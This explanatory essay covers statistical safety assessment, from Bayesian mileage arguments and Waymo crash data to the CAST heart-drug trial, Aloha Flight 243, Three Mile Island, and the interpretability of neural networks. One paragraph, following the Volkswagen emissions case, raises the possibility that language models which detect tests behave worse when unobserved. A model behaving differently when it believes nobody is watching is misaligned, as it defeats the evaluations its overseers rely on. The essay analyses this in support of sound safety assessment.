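Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge as a prior, a degree of belief that they update as results come in. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers can justify all of these probabilities. When no failures have occurred, the conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities they guessed.

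*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a method called conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the cars have met an engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the true rate of deaths per mile is no higher than the goal ε. The assessor wants to show that the rate is below a less demanding limit p. In the worst case, cars that meet the goal only just meet it, and cars that miss it have a rate just above p, where they are hardest to catch. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below p is then

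θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

For this to reach 95 per cent, the cars must drive

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues took p to be the rate for American human drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and set a goal 100 times lower. The 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death. The table shows what the formula requires.

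| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed to be 95 per cent confident that they are at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

Strong engineering evidence can therefore cut the test by three quarters, and weak evidence can make it longer. The last row also shows the danger that an assessor who is confident enough at the start does not need to test the cars at all.

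Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. If this system does not use machine learning, engineers can verify it by established methods and check how often similarly verified systems later turned out to have faults. Mechanistic understanding of one small part would then partly make up for not understanding the rest.

But 90 per cent confidence is hard to justify. By another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, someone who starts from ignorance and sees a development method succeed in all n attempts should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes in a row, and each must be a comparable system already known to be extremely safe. Driverless cars had no such history in 2020.

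With the same 90 per cent prior, a single death would raise the distance the method requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because, in the worst case, cars that meet the goal almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the cars being tested do not meet it.

An assessor can also use the method to apply evidence to a new city or a new version of the software. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles without a death in one city. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the cars, no further testing is needed there. An assessor who is 99 per cent confident needs about 19 million more miles, and one who is 80 per cent confident needs about 170 million.

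Operating records have to be detailed enough to support a judgment about safety. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. They find that if the log doesn't distinguish between these two failures, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

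### Driverless cars and the mileage argument

Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the simpler calculation to the driverless taxi company Waymo in the Center for Auto Safety podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars were no worse. Waymo had driven about 25 to 30 million miles when the episode was recorded.

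Koopman thinks even acceptably safe self-driving cars would be unlikely to drive 300 million miles without a death. Cars exactly twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of doing so. He therefore expects that nobody will know how safe the cars are until they have driven about a billion miles.

Even a billion miles might not be enough to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers would be expected to cause about ten deaths over that distance, and a driverless fleet would need to cause four or fewer for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. Cars twice as safe as human drivers would average five deaths, so they would fail this test more often than not.

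Waymo's record had grown to more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Waymo's latest published crash comparisons cover 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026, and compare its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
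|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer |

The evidence is strong for crashes with injuries. Waymo's cars had about 180 of them over a distance in which human drivers would have had more than 1000, and chance cannot explain a gap that large. Waymo raises the human figure because people do not report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

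Earlier studies also found large reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises one by Kusano and colleagues, which found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The benefit varies by type of crash. In Waymo's latest figures, its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Researchers outside the company have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of American car insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The institute also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271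 millions de miles*, although in Austin the cars crashed 4 per cent more often than human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

Some critics say that the comparison favours Waymo, because human drivers include people who are distracted or have old cars without automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. That answers the objection about old cars but not the one about distracted drivers. The average driver is still the right comparison for judging whether the taxis make the streets safer than they are now, but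 a careful driver deciding whether to take one needs a stricter standard.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Even if its cars had been involved in no fatal crashes, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit at 3 deaths in 271 million miles, or 1.1 per 100 million, almost exactly the American average that Zhao and colleagues used.

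At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a federal report from September 2025 of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell onto the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the upper limit on the death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, so the true rate could still be well above the national average. That average is a rough guide, since it includes motorways and rural roads, where Waymo's figures do not apply.

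The result for serious injuries doesn't settle the question either. The 95 per cent reduction means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Those 3 include any fatal crashes. If only one was fatal, the cars may be much safer than human drivers, but if all 3 were, the rate of fatal crashes would be close to the national average for deaths.

It is still reasonable to expect fewer deaths from cars that cause far fewer serious injuries. This expectation is based on knowledge of how people die on the roads. Waymo points out that its cars do not get drunk or distracted and are designed to keep to the speed limit. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

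But the software may also cause deaths in ways that people rarely do. Koopman describes a driverless taxi from another company, Cruise, that hit a woman, stopped, and drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Simulations of past human crashes would not include a mistake like this. If such mistakes are rare but often fatal, a company could have a poor record on deaths despite an excellent one on minor crashes.

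### What Waymo adds to the record

Waymo uses a safety case, rather than its crash record, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Waymo then uses the crash figures to check whether this process works.

The cars are also built in a way that makes some of their decisions easier to check. An AI model proposes paths, and a separate system in the car compares each one with physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the main model passes on both learned numerical codes and explicit descriptions of objects and the road layout. A checker can use these descriptions to compare a planned path with the position of a cyclist, for instance. This is harder in an "end-to-end" system, a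 single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

Other precautions deal with situations the cars have rarely met. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can compensate for one another's limitations in fog or darkness. Engineers test the software over tens of billions of simulated miles in which other traffic reacts to the car. Another AI system, called the Critic, checks simulated and real journeys for bad driving. Remote staff can give a car more information in unusual situations.

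Waymo's head of onboard software says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its operating scale. Axios notes that this position also benefits Waymo commercially, because rivals such as Tesla use the approach and would find it harder to meet the standards Waymo recommends.

The checks are less independent than they may seem, because Waymo built the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying AI model. If that model misjudges some unusual object, the car may hit it, the simulator may leave it out, and the Critic may not flag the error. Knight and Leveson found the same problem in programs that were written separately, which these systems were not. The path checker also uses AI, so it is not the simple, conventionally verified backup that would justify a strong prior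 in Zhao and colleagues' calculation. The crash figures cannot show how much each precaution contributes, because every car they cover has all of them.

### When past trials are a guide to future ones

All of these calculations assume that the system will remain the same as the one that produced the record. Waymo regularly updates its software and combines the miles from all versions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) instead requires tests to use the same software version that the safety claim covers. Koopman points out that a company could drive 300 million miles without a death and then make a change that leaves its cars a tenth as safe as human drivers.

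Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few miles for reliable comparisons, and that safety researchers often combine different versions of a technology. How much this matters depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the quarter to June 2026, or 17 million a month. Over that monthly distance, human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 11, so the company would soon notice if a new version had as many injury crashes as human drivers. But human drivers would cause only about 0.2 deaths over the same distance. To drive 300 million miles with one version at that pace, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for a year and a half.

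Koopman allows that if a company had driven far enough to have 10, 20 or 50 serious crashes while constantly changing its software, and its rate of such crashes was still low, people might credibly argue that its way of making changes was safe. They would then be trusting the company's procedures as well as its cars.

The surroundings also have to stay the same. Deming's warning about other climates applies to Waymo's figures, which include little or no driving in snow. The figures also leave out motorways, where the company paused its service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Risk varies between cities too. Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

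Another assumption is that the trials are independent. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. Koopman mentions two Waymo cars that hit the same pickup truck on the same day because it was being towed at an unusual angle. If a fleet of a thousand identical cars meets its first snowstorm, the result is closer to one trial than to a thousand, so the effective n in 3/n is much smaller than the number of miles driven. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases like this by letting assessors state how confident they are that one failure makes another more likely.

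Finally, the system has to behave the same way in tests as in use. For a steel beam, this only requires realistic test loads. It is harder to ensure for a machine that can detect a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million of its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and change how the engine ran. No number of laboratory tests would have revealed how much those cars polluted on the road. Waymo's record largely avoids this problem because it comes from ordinary taxi service.

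Developers of AI language models can't avoid this problem so easily, because they want to know how a model will behave before they release it. Some models say during tests that they suspect they are being tested. This makes test results a less certain guide to how a model will behave in use, though it does not show that the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it. If the model does behave worse then, another thousand clean tests of the same kind would lower the 3/n limit without making the model any safer to use.

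## When does knowing the mechanism mislead?

When there are too few trials to show that something is safe, people often rely on their knowledge of how it works. In the 1980s, for example, heart doctors prescribed drugs that made the heartbeat more regular, on the reasonable but untested assumption that this would save lives.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and the electrical system that makes it beat. Afterwards, the main pumping chamber often contracts too early, before it has filled with blood. One of these extra beats can trigger ventricular fibrillation, in which the chamber quivers instead of pumping and the patient dies within minutes unless treated. Doctors knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and that drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats. They reasoned that the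 drugs would therefore reduce fibrillation and sudden deaths.

To test this, 27 clinical centres began randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Doctors first gave all of them a drug and admitted to the main trial only those in whom it reduced extra beats by at least 80 per cent.

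The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
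| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 per cent on the drugs and 3.5 per cent on the placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the researchers stopped that too because of excess deaths. By then, doctors had been prescribing such drugs for years. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) cites an estimate that the drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. The estimate can only be rough, because nobody recorded which deaths the drugs had caused.

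The reasoning failed at the step from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths. Non-fatal heart problems were about as common in both groups, but more patients on the drugs died. The researchers could not explain this at the time. The usual explanation now is that the drugs slow the heart's electrical signals, and do so unevenly in muscle that is scarred or short of blood, so a signal can circle back and set off a deadly rhythm. The trial cannot show whether extra beats help to cause fibrillation or are only a sign of a damaged heart. Either way, the drugs had another effect that the doctors' reasoning left out.

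Some evidence of that effect already existed. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* mentions safety data from 1980 and 1985 that linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the financial interests of drug companies were to blame for much of what happened. He therefore denies that the case is a good reason to trust statistics over mechanisms in general.

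### When mechanistic reasoning deserves trust

Many doctors drew that lesson. Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks evidence by how well it protects against error, put randomised trials near the top and reasoning from mechanisms near the bottom, or leave such reasoning out. Howick, a philosopher of medicine, thinks they are right to be cautious about this reasoning but wrong to exclude it.

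Howick defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inferences that links a treatment, through the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that matters to patients, such as living longer. He describes two problems with it. First, the mechanisms are hard to identify. A chart of human metabolism that he reproduces in part comes with 49 notes, several of which mark a step as unknown. Second, it is hard to predict how mechanisms will respond to treatment. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

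A chain of steps can be unreliable even when each step is likely to hold. If each of four steps has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

Howick would trust mechanistic reasoning under two conditions:

- People have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome, and know how they behave under treatment.
- The reasoning explicitly allows for the complexity of these mechanisms and for the fact that their effects are only probable.

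Howick's example of reasoning that meets both is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Studies had shown that the treatment shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Anyone who knows a little about breathing can conclude that a wider windpipe will let more air through. Researchers ran a trial anyway, which confirmed this, and Howick questions whether the trial was ethical.

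The goitre example works because clinical studies had already covered everything except one short, simple step. His conditions are much harder to apply to a longer chain of steps. The first requires a doctor to know that nothing important is missing, and many heart doctors in 1985 would have said they knew that.

### The Russo-Williamson thesis

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a different rule in 2007. According to the Russo-Williamson thesis, establishing that one thing causes another in medicine normally requires evidence both that the two are correlated and that a mechanism links them. A correlation alone may be due to chance, bias or some third factor. For example, more babies are born in areas with more storks, but there is no known mechanism by which storks produce babies. Knowing a mechanism is not enough either, because another mechanism may cancel its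 effect.

Russo and Williamson point out that doctors did not fully accept that smoking causes lung cancer until they knew how it does so. Howick replies that this is a reason to reject their thesis, since governments could have saved many lives by acting on the statistics sooner. He adds that doctors use general anaesthetics although nobody fully understands how they work.

Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case for the thesis, because both kinds of evidence supported a conclusion that was at least partly wrong. Oestrogen was thought to lower fats in the blood, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting, all of which should protect the heart. Studies also found fewer deaths among women who took hormones than among women who did not. But in 2002, a large randomised trial found more heart disease and strokes among women on hormones. In the earlier studies, women who did not take hormones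 were also more likely to be murdered, suggesting that the groups differed in other ways. Some researchers still think that hormones protect the heart in women in their fifties.

Williamson told Howick that he had misunderstood the thesis, which requires evidence that some mechanism exists but does not require reasoning from its details. On this reading, a randomised trial can itself provide the evidence of a mechanism. Howick answered that using a trial in this way is circular, because it assumes that any effect must have a mechanism. Williamson's reading makes the thesis compatible with concluding that encainide and flecainide caused deaths before anyone knew how. But a good trial then meets both of the thesis's requirements, so the thesis requires little that evidence-based medicine does not. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, argue more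 modestly that evidence of mechanisms should complement evidence of correlation and not rank below it.

### Carrying a result over to new patients

Knowing a treatment's mechanism seems most useful for deciding whether a trial's result applies to people who were not in it. It helps doctors judge which differences between those people and the trial's patients matter.

After the heart trial, doctors stopped giving flecainide to people with many other kinds of heart disease, although the trial had included only heart attack survivors. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major error of interpretation. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scars and a continuing shortage of blood in the heart muscle, and notes that few of the patients had undergone operations to restore the supply. If this explanation is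 right, the drug should be less dangerous for people whose heart muscle has no scars and a good blood supply.

But a doctor who prescribed flecainide on those grounds alone would repeat the 1980s mistake of relying on a plausible mechanism and assuming that no other mechanism would interfere. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) warn in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, and that what scientists learn in a tightly controlled laboratory does not always apply outside it.

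Knowing a mechanism is more useful for warning of harm than for establishing safety. If doctors know one way a drug could cause harm, they have enough reason to be careful with a new group of patients. To conclude that the drug is safe for that group, they would have to rule out every way it could cause harm, including those nobody has thought of. Knowing the mechanism can still help them choose which patients to include in the next trial.

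### Flight 243

The sociologist Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that engineers face a similar problem to doctors, even though they design their machines and can choose parts whose behaviour they know. He defines an "epistemic accident" as one caused by a technological assumption that turns out to be wrong, although people had good reasons to believe it beforehand.

His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 with 95 people on board had just reached 24,000 feet on a short flight between Hawaiian islands when about 5.5 metres of the cabin roof tore off. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was blown out and died. The pilots landed the plane on Maui.

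The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, an account by the American aviation regulator, explains how the roof failed. The metal sheets of the aircraft's skin overlapped by about 7.5 cm, and glue and three rows of rivets held them together. When the cabin is pressurised, the skin pulls on each metre of such a joint with a force of

F = pr

where p is the difference in pressure and r is the radius of the cabin. With a pressure difference of 52,000 Pa and a radius of 1.88 m, the force is about 98,000 N, the weight of ten tonnes. Boeing meant the glue to carry this load, but the glue was difficult to apply and often bonded badly. Moisture crept into the gaps, corroded the metal and forced the sheets apart, which left the rivets to carry the load. The rivet holes had sharp edges where stress built up. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, lasting 24 minutes on average, and each one stretched the skin again.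 Small cracks grew from many neighbouring holes and then suddenly joined up.

Boeing's engineers had planned for cracks. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into panels about 25 cm square. The engineers expected a crack to turn when it reached a strap, so that a small flap would open and let the air out safely. They tested this by driving two blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as predicted. They also pressurised another section 150,000 times, twice the number they expected in an aircraft's working life, without causing a major crack. But Downer points out that this section was new, properly glued and kept in a dry laboratory. The blades also made a single tear, not a row of tiny cracks.

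Acting on the mistaken belief also made it harder to correct. Everyone expected a tear in the skin to be obvious and harmless, so an inspection programme for ageing aircraft left out the skin.

America's National Transportation Safety Board instead voted four to one that the probable cause was the airline's failure to find the damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989). The airline's president said there was substantial evidence that the cracks were undetectable, but a passenger had noticed one as she boarded. The dissenting board member, Joseph Nall, thought the whole industry shared responsibility for neglecting old aircraft. Airlines had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and in 1987 Boeing advised them to inspect several, including the joint that later failed. The FAA required inspection of only two, neither of which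 was the one that failed.

Downer accepts that other readings of the accident are possible, but argues that epistemic accidents must exist anyway, because even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain. That is a good argument that they can happen, but it does not show how common they are. Flight 243 is at best a mixed example, since Boeing's belief in the tear straps was reasonable at first but became less so as reports of corrosion and cracks came in.

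### Why airliners are reliable

Airliners crash surprisingly rarely, given that engineering knowledge is so fallible and tests cannot confirm reliability as high as they need. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) explains that manufacturers achieve this reliability by changing their designs very slowly and investigating every failure. After the de Havilland Comet crashes of the 1950s, for example, they learned not to give airliners windows with sharp corners. Downer argues that regulators really judge a new airliner's reliability by the record of very similar earlier aircraft, although they appear to calculate it from tests and models.

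Concorde departed from this pattern. Its wings, alloys and cruising height were all new to civil aviation, and it had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. At a rate of one crash per million flights, the chance of any crash in that many flights would have been about 5 per cent. The crash therefore supports Downer's view, but it is only one accident. Downer concludes in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that people should doubt claims of near-perfect safety for technologies such as nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to build a comparable record.

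Downer reports several objections. The historian Edward Constant remarked that "most of our stuff works most of the time", whatever philosophers may say about the limits of tests. Downer agrees, but replies that small errors matter much more when the claim is that something fails less than once in a billion hours. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aircraft engineers regarded the change from aluminium to composite materials as radical, which suggests that airliners can change a great deal and stay safe. Downer answers that military aircraft had used composites for decades, and that calling this change radical shows how cautious the industry is. But he has no clear measure of how new a design is, so it would be easy to classify any successful change as small.

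His account also leaves an important role for understanding. Someone has to judge whether a new aircraft is similar enough to earlier ones for their record to apply, as a doctor must with a new patient and the patients in a trial. An engineer who does not know why the old design worked may not notice which change matters.

### Understanding the parts but not the whole

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow described accidents in which engineers understand every part of a system but not how the parts will interact. He thought such accidents were unavoidable in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning one event leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

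Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It began when moisture from a blocked filter caused valves to cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed, and a tag covered a light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water kept escaping through the open valve, while a gauge seemed to show that the reactor had too much water. The operators therefore cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

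As Downer notes, engineers learned almost nothing new about valves from the accident. They already knew that valves stick and that warning lights can mislead, but they had not worked out what would happen if these particular faults occurred together.

At least part of the combination of faults at Three Mile Island was foreseeable, although Perrow considered such accidents impossible to predict because small faults can combine in too many ways. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They realised what was wrong in time to prevent serious damage. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

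### Incomplete, false, or at the wrong level

Knowing a mechanism can mislead people when what they believe is true but leaves out something important. For example, doctors once advised parents to lay babies on their fronts so that they would not choke on vomit. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* points out that a baby in this position can suffocate against a pillow. The best protection is to measure the outcome that matters, such as deaths, instead of a step on the way to it.

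False understanding is a wrong account of the mechanism. Boeing's engineers, for example, were wrong about how cracks would behave in an old, corroded fuselage. To find such an error, engineers need to vary conditions that shouldn't matter under their theory, such as by testing badly glued joints in salty air. More tests on new, dry fuselage sections would only have made Boeing's engineers more confident.

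The engineers at Three Mile Island could correctly explain each valve and gauge, but this was the wrong level of description. They needed to know how the whole plant would behave, including what the operators would conclude from its instruments. They could not learn this by testing the parts separately, however thoroughly, so they needed to rehearse combinations of faults with real operators at the controls.

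It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether an understanding was incomplete or false. The heart doctors' understanding was incomplete if extra beats do cause fibrillation, because they overlooked the drugs' other effects, but it was false if extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart.

The what-if questions that de Jong and De Haro use to test understanding would not have exposed either mistake. A leading cardiologist in 1986, asked what would happen if a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, might well have said the patient would be less likely to die. An examiner with the same training would have marked the answer correct.

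## Do we understand neural networks?

Some researchers say that nobody knows how neural networks work, while others say that people obviously do, because they built them. People who disagree about this often have different levels of understanding in mind. The engineers at Three Mile Island, for example, understood their plant at the level of valves and gauges but not as a whole.

Both sides accept the same basic facts. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero:

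output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Developers choose the architecture, which is the number of neurons and how they connect, but they don't choose the weights. These start out random. During training, a computer measures the network's error E on examples and changes each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces it:

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first learns in this way to predict the next word of a text. It can have hundreds of billions of weights.

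The question "do we understand it?" can therefore refer to at least four kinds of knowledge.

| What one might know | State of knowledge for a large language model |
|---|---|
| The architecture and arithmetic | Its developers can write down every operation |
| The training procedure | Its developers know the recipe, though they found much of it by trial and error |
| The algorithm that the trained network uses | Researchers know fragments |
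| Why training produced that algorithm and not another | Researchers know very little |

Programmers know the algorithm in ordinary software because they wrote it, but developers of a neural network have to look for its algorithm after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that does this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines it as producing falsifiable explanations of what causes what inside a trained model.

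### Marr's three levels

The British neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way to separate these questions in his book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982. He distinguished three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system, and illustrated them with a cash register.

The computational level describes what a machine computes and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices because a customer should owe the same amount whatever order the items come in. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level describes what physically carries out those steps, such as toothed wheels or a chip.

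Knowing two of Marr's levels isn't enough to work out the third. Two cash registers with the same chip can add the same prices by different methods, one in decimal and the other in binary. Marr's scheme also doesn't cover how a system came about, including why training produced a particular algorithm.

### The argument that people already know the mechanism

*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) disputes the claim that nobody understands these systems. It points out that people designed and built the networks, and that they know what the networks are for and which mathematical function each is supposed to approximate. The paper also argues that the word "understanding" has no technical meaning in this debate, and that talk of mystery helps to sell artificial intelligence. It adds that experts understand pendulums and databases even though nobody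 can fully predict them.

They also compare a neuron to logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a measurement into a probability. A neuron does almost the same arithmetic. They ask why someone who understands one neuron would stop understanding when there are thousands. In their account, the part people do not understand is the data that the network stores in compressed form.

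Alon Zakai, a computer scientist who also draws on neuroscience, replied in a 2026 essay that uses Marr's levels. He accepts that people understand neural networks at the top and bottom levels, but argues that they do not know the algorithms in between. He gives the example of a chess program. Knowing that it plays chess and runs on a certain processor does little to help someone beat it, but if they learn that it looks only three moves ahead, they can prepare a threat that takes four.

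His answer to the comparison with logistic regression is that many neurons together can do things that one cannot. A very small example shows this. Suppose a network should output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron adds up w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so its totals for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) always have the same sum as its totals for (1, 0) and (0, 1). No choice of weights can make both of the first pair low and both of the second pair high. Two neurons can do it between them, if the network subtracts twice the output of one from the output of the other:

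max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases. Anyone who can follow the sum understands this small network completely, so groups of neurons aren't impossible to understand just because they can do more than one neuron can. Larger networks are harder to understand because, with enough neurons, they can in principle carry out any algorithm, and the equation for one neuron doesn't show which algorithm a particular network uses.

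Zakai treats the point about data in a similar way. A chess network trains on far more games than it could memorise, so it has to compress them, and there are many ways to do that. It might reduce each position to a count of the pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This compresses the data, but it is also an algorithm for judging positions. He concludes that Guest and colleagues are using a different but legitimate sense of "understanding". The word "mechanistic" is also used in two senses. They apply it to the structure that people designed, while interpretability researchers apply it to the algorithm that the network learned.

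### A network that adds

A network small enough to take apart is a good test of both arguments. In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and four colleagues published a study of a network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. Their network worked with 113 "hours", so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

The network had about 227,000 weights, and the researchers trained it on roughly 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums. They could read every weight exactly, but the weights looked like noise. Nanda then noticed that some of them rose and fell in regular waves, and from this he and his colleagues worked out how the network computed the sums.

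The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, with 113 positions 3.19° apart. The number 100 sits at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. Adding the angles gives 477.9°, which is one full turn and 117.9°, the position of 37. The network can't add angles directly, so it uses a rule from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It does this on five circles at once. On each one, the numbers run round at a different speed k, so that neighbouring numbers are k × 3.19° apart. To choose between possible answers c, the network in effect computes

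cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for each speed and adds up the results. The right answer scores 1 at every speed. A wrong answer can come close at one speed but not at all of them. For 100 + 50, the answer 45 scores 0.998 at speed 14, which is one of the five the network used, but −0.99 at speed 35, which is another.

Guest and colleagues are right that nothing here is beyond ordinary mathematics. However, everything on their list of what people know was known before training began and stayed the same while the network changed greatly. After about 1,400 rounds of training, the network had memorised the sums it trained on and got most of the others wrong. By about 14,000 rounds, it got almost all of them right. Knowing the architecture, the purpose and the function it was supposed to approximate would therefore not help anyone tell the memorising network from the one that can add.

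Anyone with the weights can calculate the network's output for any sum by doing exactly what the computer does when it runs the network. This seems to meet the definition of first-principles understanding, since it derives the behaviour from the design, but it offers no shortcut. An engineer can use the cantilever formula to find how far a beam will bend without building it, whereas someone who multiplies out 227,000 weights has only run the network by hand. The formula with five speeds is a shortcut, and it also covers sums that nobody has tried.

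The case gives less support to Zakai's claim that the algorithm matters in practice. A user who wants to know whether this network adds correctly can try all 12,769 sums in a moment without knowing the algorithm. Knowing the algorithm becomes useful when there are too many inputs to try, as with chess or ordinary language, or when somebody wants to change the network.

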